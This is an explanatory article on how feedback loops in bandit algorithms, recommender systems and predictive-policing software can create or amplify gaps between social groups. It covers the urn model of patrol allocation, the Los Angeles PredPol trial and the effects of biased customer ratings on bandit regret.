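# Feedback loops that amplify societal bias in bandit and recommender systems, and how to monitor for them

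## How bandit and recommender systems learn from their own choices

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the result of that option only, and adjusts its later picks. A recommender system selects and orders items, such as videos, products or job listings, for each user of an online platform. Websites use both to decide which stories, advertisements and people get attention. Both learn from data that their own earlier choices helped to produce. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect the data or people that its later decisions depend on. Researchers study these loops because a small difference in how a system treats two social groups, such as women and men looking for work, can grow as the system runs. The difference can also stay the same or shrink, depending on how the system picks and how its picks affect the people who receive them.

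### One round of a bandit algorithm

Bandit algorithms are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can find the best one only by playing them. Each option the algorithm can pick is therefore called an arm, and the number it is designed to maximize is called the reward.

Yahoo's front page supplies a concrete case. Its main panel highlighted one story from a pool that human editors maintained. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of story as a bandit problem in which every visit is one round:

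1. Pick. The algorithm receives a description of the visitor and of each article in the pool, and picks one article.
2. Observe. A click counts as a reward of 1, no click as 0.
3. Update. The algorithm adds the result to its data on that article and revises its estimate of how likely similar visitors are to click.

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), which deals with the same panel, reports that the visitor's description could include age and gender. Social categories can therefore enter the calculation directly. There was a commercial reason to use such descriptions, because on a data set of over 33 million events, Li and colleagues' algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that treated all visitors alike.

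When a website chooses which articles to display, it gets no data on the ones it leaves out. This is selective feedback, in which results are seen only for the options or people that were chosen. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts it with investing, where someone who buys one stock can still look up how all the others did that day. A website cannot look up whether a visitor would have clicked on a different headline. If the estimate for a displayed article is too high, further showings will correct it, but an estimate so low that it keeps an article off the page goes uncorrected.

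### Regret, and the rules for choosing

The usual yardstick for a bandit algorithm is regret, the total reward lost by comparison with always picking the best option. Over T rounds it is

R(T) = T × M − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T),

where M is the average reward of the best arm and m₁, m₂ and so on are the average rewards of the arms that the algorithm picked in each round. Suppose one advertisement draws clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%. Each showing of the weaker one costs 0.02 clicks on average, so a thousand showings add 20 to the regret. The sum treats all rounds alike, whoever the visitor was. An algorithm can therefore have low regret overall while most of its mistakes fall on one small group.

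The simplest rule, called greedy, always picks the arm with the highest estimate so far. Early luck can keep it on an inferior arm. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a starting estimate of 0.5 for each. If the algorithm tries the worst arm first and it succeeds twice, that arm's estimate rises while the other two stay at 0.5. More data bring the estimate to its true value of 0.7, but this is still above 0.5, so the algorithm keeps picking the worst arm. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that this is why the greedy rule's regret generally grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

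The remedy is exploration: picking an option to learn about it, although another looks better at the moment. Three rules for doing so are common, and a single set of results, again from Russo and colleagues, is enough to compare them. Advertisement A has had 600 successes in 1,000 showings, B has had 400 in 1,000, and C has had 2 in 5. (Real click rates are far lower, but the arithmetic is easier this way.)

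Epsilon-greedy usually picks the option with the highest estimated reward, but sometimes picks at random. With epsilon set at 0.1, it picks A in about nine rounds out of ten and chooses at random from all three options in the rest. B gets as many of these random picks as C on average, even though a thousand results already give a fairly precise estimate of B's value.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, and the bonus is larger for arms with fewer results. In one standard version, UCB1, an arm's score is its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round number and n is the number of times the algorithm has picked that arm. After 2,005 rounds, the bonus is 0.12 for A and B and 1.74 for C. The scores are 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C, so the algorithm shows C next. As Slivkins points out, an arm can score highly because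 its average is high or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to pick it. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm picks an arm more often. If C kept succeeding at a rate of 0.4, the algorithm would show it for about 140 more rounds before switching to A.

Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates of each arm. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. The distributions for A and B are narrow, around 0.6 and 0.4, while the one for C is wide because five showings are compatible with many rates. A has the highest draw about 82% of the time and C about 18%, and these shares equal the probability, given the results so far, that each arm is the best.

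The chance that each advertisement appears in the next round is then:

| Rule | A (600 of 1,000) | B (400 of 1,000) | C (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| UCB1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |

Each entry is a propensity, the probability with which the system picked an option at the moment it picked it.

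The rules also differ in how fast their regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Slivkins proves that, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret grows no faster than T to the power 2/3 for epsilon-greedy and no faster than the square root of T for UCB1. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the same square-root rate for Thompson sampling. Over a million rounds, these rates work out to roughly 10,000 for epsilon-greedy and 1,000 for the other two.

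For social groups, column C matters most. A minority group usually supplies fewer results than a majority, so the estimates for it are less certain, and the four rules differ most in how they treat uncertain options. All the guarantees, however, assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed and that the reward measures what the operator cares about.

### How a recommender system differs

A basic bandit fills one slot, learns after every round and faces a world that does not change. Recommender systems differ in all three ways. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a model estimates how likely each user is to click, watch or buy each item. In the standard architecture, one neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, another does the same for the item, and the estimate depends on how well the two lists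 match. A fast search finds promising candidates, a more complex model ranks them, and the user sees the highest-ranked items first.

People look mostly at the top of a ranked list, so two items with almost equal scores can end up with very different exposure, meaning how often and how prominently each is shown. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that this would happen even if every score were perfectly accurate. Cutting the feedback loop does not remove the difference either.

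Engineers typically update the model in batches by retraining it, which means fitting it again on logs of user behavior that include the results of its earlier decisions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, draw this as a circle from users to data, data to model, and model back to users. The logs are harder to interpret than a bandit's reward. A user who never bought a product may have disliked it or never seen it, and clicks on the top item partly reflect its position.

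Users' interests also change over time. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) confirmed this in 45.8 million visits to the Yahoo panel over ten days in May 2009. News goes stale on its own, so this shift is not evidence of a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues describe how recommendations can also change people's interests, so that the next model learns from the altered behaviour. Telling the two kinds of change apart requires comparing users who received different recommendations.

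A recommender that shows the items with the highest scores is in effect following the greedy rule with slower updates. De Pasquale and colleagues regard recommenders that use reinforcement learning to plan over many rounds as largely experimental. Still, bandit and recommender systems overlap. Russo and colleagues list Netflix and LinkedIn among the companies that have used Thompson sampling, and Li and colleagues describe showing random stories to a small share of visitors and the current favourites to the rest.

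### Five places where a decision can feed back

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) sorts them by the part of the process that a decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and later versions learn from native speakers only |
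| Individual | The person | A reader's political opinion moves towards the news articles that the system recommends |
| Feature | The recorded features | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises, or defaults and it falls |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A lender charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
| Model | The training data | An employer learns how well people work only from those it hired |

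The model loop is another name for selective feedback, and every bandit algorithm has it by construction. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) use the same classification and treat this loop as the typical one for recommenders, since only recommended items receive feedback. Loops often occur together. For example, a refused loan can discourage the next application, leave a gap in the lender's data and damage the applicant's finances.

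Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single video, which the system recommended to anyone whose predicted interest was above one half. For the sampling loop, they set average interest at 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users without a recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to the groups already present. The second group fell from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps. Much of this decline follows from the assumption that every user without a recommendation quits. The simulation shows that a loop can drive one group off a platform, but it does not estimate how fast that happens on a real one.

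The feature loop had the opposite effect. Both groups were equally interested, but the recorded data understated the second group's interest by 0.2. New recommendations produced accurate readings, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared. In the model loop, predictions soon became accurate for the first group but took much longer for the second, because few of its members crossed the threshold and supplied data. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias, so finding a loop in a system does not show whether the gap will widen, narrow or persist.

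### When a gap counts as amplified

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in exposure, decisions, errors or outcomes. It may exist in society before anyone builds a system, and a system may reproduce it unchanged. Amplification, in the strict sense, is growth in a disparity that the feedback loop causes, measured against the same system without the loop:

amplification at time t = disparity with the loop at time t − disparity without the loop at time t.

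The second term usually has to come from a frozen model, a copy that engineers train once and never update. For example, a job site might show well-paid vacancies to 12% of men and 10% of women at launch, a gap of two percentage points. A year later the gap is five points. If a frozen copy serving comparable users now has a gap of four points, perhaps because the mix of vacancies has changed, the loop accounts for one point of the increase. If the frozen copy has a gap of six points, the loop has narrowed the gap by one point, even though the site's gap has grown since launch. A gap that the system only reproduces may still be unjust or unlawful, but stopping the retraining will not remove it.

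Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give an example in which the way a model chooses labels determines whether retraining amplifies a bias in the data or preserves it. In a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the likelier label will label every new picture "nurse". If people post pictures with these labels and engineers collect them for retraining, the share labelled "nurse" grows. For example, adding 900 machine-labelled pictures to 900 human-labelled ones raises it from 600 of 900 (67%) to 1,500 of 1,800 (83%). A model that assigned labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at about two thirds through any number of rounds.

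Taori and Hashimoto measure amplification against the original human labels, which is a broader measure than the strict one. Before any retraining, their first model already raises the share of nurses from 67% in the labels to 100% in its predictions, and a frozen copy would do the same. This increase comes from the prediction rule, and the feedback loop causes only the later drift in the data.

They also prove that such drift can be bounded. If no retrained model departs from the bias of its training data by more than δ, and each round adds m human-labelled and k machine-labelled examples, the total departure from the human data stays within δ × (m + k)/m. This bound is 2δ with equal numbers of both and 10δ with nine machine labels for each human one. The proof treats the pictures themselves as given, so it covers the model loop but not users who quit or change their habits.

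A test on a fixed data set cannot detect amplification, because the system's choices do not change the data it learns from. Most research on remedies still relies on such tests. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found 24 that had tried out a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or on live users. Of these, 54% reported only performance measures such as clicks, which could not have revealed a growing gap between groups.

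### Four accounts of when a gap grows

There are four competing explanations of when amplification happens, and more than one can apply to the same system. One is that the system's records are one-sided. Data accumulate wherever the system already looks, so a gap can appear between groups that do not differ. Researchers have modelled this process as drawing balls from an urn. Testing this explanation requires the probability with which the system made each pick (its propensity) and results for some people or places that it would normally pass over.

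One explanation for bias in these systems is that the rewards they learn from are prejudiced. If customers rate one group's work below its true value, even an algorithm that learns perfectly from the ratings will undervalue that work. More ratings of the same kind cannot reveal the error, so an operator needs a second measure of value that does not depend on the same raters.

When recommendations change users' behaviour, the next model trains on behaviour that the previous model influenced. To check for this, an operator has to follow users through successive rounds of retraining and compare them with similar users served by a model that is not retrained.

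In the remaining account, by contrast, exploration narrows gaps between groups, because trying uncertain options corrects low estimates for groups with little data. The evidence for this would be each group's errors and regret over time, along with a count of who received the exploratory picks, since those people bear the risk of poor choices while the system learns.

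## One-sided records: how a system can create a gap by looking where it already looks

Researchers have developed the first account mostly by studying predictive policing. A police force feeds its past crime records into a program that forecasts where crime is most likely. Officers patrol there, and the crimes they find are added to the records used for the next forecast. In bandit terms, each district is an arm and each recorded crime is a reward. Officers can record only what they are present to see, so the records can drift away from the real pattern of crime even if every entry is true and officers treat every suspect fairly.

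### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested the idea with an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software, had published in a journal. The algorithm comes from seismology. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, each recorded crime raises the forecast for the same place for a while:

predicted rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

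Here θ is the average number of further crimes that follow from one crime, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes, and do not include race.

Any such test is difficult because there is no complete record of crime to compare with police records. Drug use is a partial exception, because health surveys measure it. Lum and Isaac combined a national survey from 2011 with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated users were spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city. When they ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the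 same in both groups.

This twofold gap came from the records, so a model that was never updated would have shown it too. To study the loop itself, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which every targeted patrol added 20% to the crimes recorded in that place. With these extra crimes, the predicted rate in targeted places rose steadily further above the rate elsewhere than it did without them. This widening is amplification in the strict sense, but its speed depends on the assumed 20%.

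In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied to several objections. One was that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered that the Oakland data also included reports without an arrest. Another was that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because the surveys offered a comparison, although PredPol did not forecast it. Lum also replied more generally that the loop would distort the data even if they were representative at the start. The Oakland simulation could not establish this, since its data were one-sided from the beginning.

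### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, supplied a proof. They reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B, and represented the crime records as an urn with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
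2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If there is a discovery, add one ball of the same colour.

The aim is to match each district's share of patrols to its share of crime. The assumptions are generous, because the officer is equally observant everywhere and never makes a mistake.

Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate. The long-run share of patrols in A is then a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The shared crime rate does not affect the result. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, and the district that comes out ahead gets three quarters of the patrols on average, even though the districts and their starting records are identical. With 80 red balls and 20 black ones,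 A's final share will lie between about 72% and 87% in 95 runs out of 100. The first few discoveries change the proportions much more in a small urn than in a large one. Chance can therefore create a new gap when the history is short, while a long one-sided history tends to persist.

If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead goes to 100%, whatever the starting numbers of red and black balls, as long as there is at least one of each. This happens because each black ball leads to slightly more new balls than each red one, and the advantage compounds.

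The theorem describes the limit, which the system can take a very long time to approach. With 100 balls of each colour and one patrol a day, the average growth rates imply that B would need more than 350 years to reach even 60% of the patrols. The process is faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the system discards old records, because new discoveries then carry more weight.

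Both conditions held when Ensign and colleagues filled the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with the runner-up, which had 379, and then with a randomly chosen district that had 7. The estimated true rates were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. A force that allocated patrols in proportion to these rates would send 56.7% of them to the top district in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, both urns converged towards sending every patrol to the top district, even though in the first comparison that district started with 61.6% of the balls, close to its 56.7% share of estimated incidents.

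### Correcting the count

We can remove the error because it has a simple form. Let a and b be the true crime rates in A and B, and let p be the current share of patrols in A. In each round the urn gains a red ball with probability p × a and a black ball with probability (1 − p) × b. The two colours should grow in the ratio a to b, but the factors p and 1 − p distort that ratio.

Ensign and colleagues add one step. After a discovery, draw a second ball, and record the crime only if the two colours differ. A crime in A then enters the records with probability 1 − p and a crime in B with probability p, so the chances of adding a ball become:

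- red: p × a × (1 − p)
- black: (1 − p) × b × p

Both now contain the same factor, p(1 − p), so their ratio is a to b however uneven the patrols are. For example, suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and find a crime on 20% of visits in each. They discover 180 crimes in A and 20 in B. Discarding 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B leaves 18 in each.

Survey statisticians solve the same problem by inverse-probability weighting, in which each observation counts as 1 divided by the probability of collecting it. In the example, 180/0.9 and 20/0.1 both equal 200. Multiplying the weights 1/p and 1/(1 − p) by p(1 − p) gives 1 − p and p, which are the probabilities of keeping a record in the urn. Discarding records therefore makes the same correction as weighting them. Discarding is practical because the operator only has to filter the forecasting program's input and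 can leave the program alone, but it wastes data, in this case 164 of the 200 records. Neither method provides information about a district that officers never visit, which is one argument for exploration.

With the filter, the Oakland urns appeared to settle at the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues then applied it to the PredPol algorithm itself in 300 simulated runs of a year each, retraining every day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the filter, the forecasts differed wildly from run to run and did not approach the correct shares. The filtered forecasts fluctuated around those shares, though they were still quite noisy. The filter corrects only for where officers go. If officers find more crime per visit in one district because they stop more people there, the filtered records will still contain that difference.

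### Why residents' reports weaken the loop without removing it

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive from both districts wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight of residents' reports in the records and 1 − w the weight of officers' discoveries. If both follow the true crime rates, the result of Ensign and colleagues can be rearranged to say that A's long-run share of patrols, x, satisfies

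x = a(w + (1 − w)x) / [a(w + (1 − w)x) + b(w + (1 − w)(1 − x))].

When the records contain only reports, w is 1 and the right-hand side becomes a/(a + b), the correct share. For any smaller w, x stays on the right-hand side, because a district with more patrols still gains extra records from them. Solving the equation for the earlier examples gives these long-run shares for the district with more crime:

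| Weight of residents' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | Oakland, top district and runner-up | Oakland, top district and random district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 78% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 1 (correct share) | 52% | 57% | 61% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete runaway, and equal weights bring the shares within five percentage points of the correct ones. If the two crime rates are equal, any weight above zero eventually leads to an even split. The loop should therefore matter most for offences that police mainly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and much less for burglary or car theft, which victims usually report.

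But reports help only as far as they reflect real crime. *Bias in Algorithms* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022) simulated cases where residents of one neighbourhood reported crimes more than twice as often as residents of another. When true crime rates were nearly equal, the neighbourhood with less crime could end up with most of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues' filter would not prevent this, because it does not adjust residents' reports.

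### How the forecasting method changes the loop

The urn model allocates patrols in exact proportion to past records, but many forecasting methods exaggerate differences in the data. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights compared the two approaches in an invented city where only a third of crimes entered the records and a police visit made detection five times as likely. Two neighbourhoods had the same crime rate, but one started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. Under proportional allocation, the split stayed the same. When the agency used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, the neighbourhood that started with 80% had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

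In ten runs with naive Bayes from an even start, all patrols still ended up in one neighbourhood, the first in five runs and the second in the other five. Some runs took 75 weeks and one took more than 400. The classifier had treated chance variation as a real difference, and each new patrol then produced data that seemed to confirm it. Taori and Hashimoto found the same contrast, using photographs of health workers, between a model that always chooses the more likely label and one that keeps to the original proportions.

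The agency's second simulation used an aftershock model like PredPol's on 25 neighbourhoods and concentrated patrols on the five with the highest forecasts. True crime rates were the same everywhere, but the historical records showed more crime in five neighbourhoods. After a year, the forecasts had risen for those five and fallen for the others. When the agency started from records that matched the true rates exactly, the forecasts still came to overstate crime in the top five. Accurate historical data therefore do not prevent this distortion if patrols are always concentrated on a fixed number of top places. The agency recommends limits on extreme forecasts, higher reporting rates and the kind of filtering Ensign and colleagues proposed. It also notes that real police forces do not follow forecasts automatically.

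Older methods can have the same problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest. The study simulated 300 days in each of eight scenarios, with different numbers of officers, types of crime and reporting rates. On average over the 300 days, police using PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios, and PredPol had the smallest gap in patrols between mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods in five.

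Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer in the short run but amplified bias faster, so its advantage might not last. But the comparison depends on how much history the maps use. Maps of the past month's crime produced the fastest-growing racial gap in patrols in five of the eight scenarios, while maps of the past year's crime produced the slowest-growing gap in four. This fits the urn model, in which a system with a short memory drifts sooner. In some scenarios the gap meant more patrols in white neighbourhoods, so one-sided records can disadvantage any group, depending on where there is the most data.

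### The Los Angeles trial

Evidence from real patrols is much scarcer. The main experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time to spare. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the PredPol algorithm or from the division's own crime analysts, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests of Black, Latino and white people on algorithm days with those on analyst days.

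| Division | Arrests, analyst days | Arrests, algorithm days | Black and Latino share, analyst days | Black and Latino share, algorithm days | Arrests inside boxes, analyst days | Arrests inside boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

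(The North Hollywood figures for algorithm days include an adjustment for the smaller number of such days.)

The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and other days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill.

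The trial was large enough to detect a shift of about five percentage points in the make-up of a division's arrests. But only 6% of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect the division's total. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the boxes on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, but the numbers are so small that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. Brantingham and colleagues add that they had no data on stops and searches, and that arrests could have been biased on both analyst and algorithm days.

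The trial's design matters more than its sample size for detecting feedback. The trial randomised days within each division, so crimes recorded on algorithm days and analyst days entered the same records. If the algorithm's patrols had gradually skewed those records, the analysts would have used the skewed records too, and both groups of days would have shifted together. To detect that shift, the police would have had to assign whole divisions to one method or the other, or compare the live forecasts with those of a frozen model.

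The trial also tested PredPol under conditions where the urn model predicts the weakest feedback loop, because it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles using crimes that the public had reported. A null result therefore does not contradict Lum and Isaac's simulation of drug crime. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from offences that police have discretion to pursue.

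### What became of PredPol

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, describes the Los Angeles analysis as the work of PredPol's founders. It also reports that another study from 2018, led by one of the founders, estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers had found a way to reduce the difference with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it, saying it would give less protection to neighbourhoods with the most victims.

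Outsiders could examine real forecasts after Gizmodo reporters found them on an unprotected server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them, from 38 American police departments between 2018 and 2021. In 20 of the jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median area, or none. The same was true of Black residents in 4 jurisdictions and Latino residents in 7. This is a large disparity in exposure to possible patrols, but the analysis cannot establish how much feedback contributed to it, because there was no version of the system without the loop for comparison.

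The loop also may not always have closed, because a forecast can skew later data only if officers act on it and record what they find. In the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest data, arrests in an area were as frequent on days without a forecast as on days with one. Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only department to supply more than a few days of data on where officers had gone. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Plainfield officers visited 129 of 23,760 forecast locations, and officials called even those visits coincidences. Fewer than 100 of the remaining forecasts, under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

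Los Angeles had systems for tracking where officers went, but their records conflicted. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2019) compared two counts of the time officers had spent in PredPol's boxes. For the Devonshire area, one system showed 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. Without reliable data on where officers went, nobody could estimate the p needed to apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.

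The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The police chief said the reason was its cost during the coronavirus pandemic, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code.

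## Prejudiced rewards: when the signal the system learns from is itself unfair

In the urn model, every recorded crime had really happened, and the error came from where officers had looked. A system can also treat a group unfairly when it has plenty of results for everyone, because the results are wrong. For example, customers may give a good worker from a minority group four stars instead of five, or users may click less on a profile with a foreign name. These are biased rewards, meaning that they are systematically higher or lower than the true value for one group.

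The remedies for one-sided records fail when the reward itself is biased. Ensign and colleagues' filter does not change what the records contain. Exploration helps when an estimate is low because data are scarce, which is the argument for using it in hiring algorithms. But here, each exploratory pick adds another rating with the same bias.

### A penalty of one point

Suppose a platform uses a bandit algorithm to choose whether to send customers a worker from group A or group B. Both groups do the job well 60% of the time, but customers unfairly mark one in every hundred of B's jobs as a failure, so B's recorded success rate is 59%.

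Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that an algorithm must keep testing an arm that looks worse if it is to perform well on every problem of this kind. In the long run, it has to pick that arm at least about

ln T / kl(p, q)

times in T rounds, where p is the arm's average reward and q is the best arm's. The term kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives it as

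kl(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the average evidence that one result supplies for a rate of p rather than q. For 0.59 and 0.60 it is only 0.0002078, because one job provides almost no information about a one-point difference. The numerator, ln T, is the total evidence the algorithm needs, which is 13.82 for a million rounds. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) explains why it needs this much. Mistaking the worse arm for the best could reduce the reward in every round, so the algorithm has to keep the chance of that mistake below about 1 in T.

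Dividing 13.82 by 0.0002078 gives about 66,500 picks for B, or 7% of the million. An efficient algorithm will not pick B much more often than that, because further tests would look wasteful. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) describes a version of the upper confidence bound rule that achieves this minimum in the long run.

The result is worse if B is the better group, with a true success rate of 65%, but customers' ratings put it at 55%:

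| | B as good as A | B better than A |
|---|---|---|
| True success rates of A and B | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.65 |
| Recorded success rates of A and B | 0.60 and 0.59 | 0.60 and 0.55 |
| Picks of B in a million | about 66,500 (7%) | about 2,700 (0.3%) |
| Regret calculated from the ratings | about 665 | about 134 |
| True regret | 0 | about 49,900 |

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the recorded gap, so a gap five times as wide leaves B with about a twenty-fifth of the picks. Regret does not help detect the problem. In the left-hand column, the platform loses nothing by neglecting B, because A's workers are just as good. In the right-hand column, it loses almost 50,000 good jobs, yet its own figures look better than in the left-hand column.

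B's share of picks falls as the system gathers more data. Extending the run from one million rounds to ten million adds only about 11,000 picks for B, which brings its share below 1%. Epsilon-greedy would guarantee B at least about 5% of picks if epsilon is 0.1, but it would still rank B second.

The formula describes only the long run. For 10,000 rounds it would give B more than 44,000 picks, which is impossible. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that algorithms pick all arms almost equally often at first and follow the logarithmic pattern only in a final phase. Some algorithms stay well below the formula's value for as long as any experiment could run, so 66,500 is a guide to the size of the effect, not a forecast. Because the picks start out nearly even, a platform that checks them after a few thousand jobs could miss a penalty that later shuts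 B out.

The gap in ratings stays at one point while the gap in picks grows. A model frozen early, when the picks were nearly even, would have kept them nearly even, so this growth is amplification in the strict sense. Few real systems treat a whole group as one arm, but a model can learn the same penalty if its inputs include group membership or a correlate of it, such as name or neighbourhood.

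### Estimating a fixed penalty

If everyone in a group suffers the same penalty, an algorithm can try to estimate it and add it back. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, worked out what this costs. In their model,

rating = true value + z × ω + random noise.

The true value is a weighted sum of the option's features, with unknown weights. The number z is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and ω is the unknown bias. Regret is measured in true value, but the algorithm receives only ratings.

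Within a group, the ratings put options in the right order, because they all carry the same penalty. Comparing the best options of the two groups is harder. Suppose an employer can hire three kinds of candidate, and ω is 0.05:

| Candidate | Group | Training | True value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Favoured | Full programming course | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Q | Penalised | Full design course | 0.65 | 0.60 |
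| R | Penalised | One fifth of the programming course | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Q is the best choice, but P has the highest rating. However often the employer hires P and Q, their ratings remain 0.65 and 0.60, and they would be the same if there were no penalty and P really were better. The employer can tell these cases apart by using candidate R, who has a fifth of P's training and therefore a fifth of P's true value. Adding P's and R's ratings cancels the bias, so the sum of 0.72 is 1.2 times P's true value. P is therefore worth 0.60, ω is 0.05, and Q is worth 0.65.

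The employer knows from the start that R is worse than Q, since both belong to the same group. Each hire of R yields 0.53 less than hiring Q, but without hiring R the employer cannot measure the penalty. Standard algorithms drop options like R early, so they can settle on P permanently.

This need to pick poor options explains why regret grows faster. Suppose the algorithm spends n rounds on options like R, losing a roughly constant amount of reward each round. Its error in estimating the bias is then about 1/√n. If the best options of the two groups differ by about that much, the algorithm may choose the wrong one and lose about T/√n over the remaining rounds. The total loss, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and is then also of that order. In an ordinary bandit problem, the algorithm learns by picking the leading options, and a wrong pick loses little when these are close in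 value. Worst-case regret then grows only as √T, as it does for UCB1.

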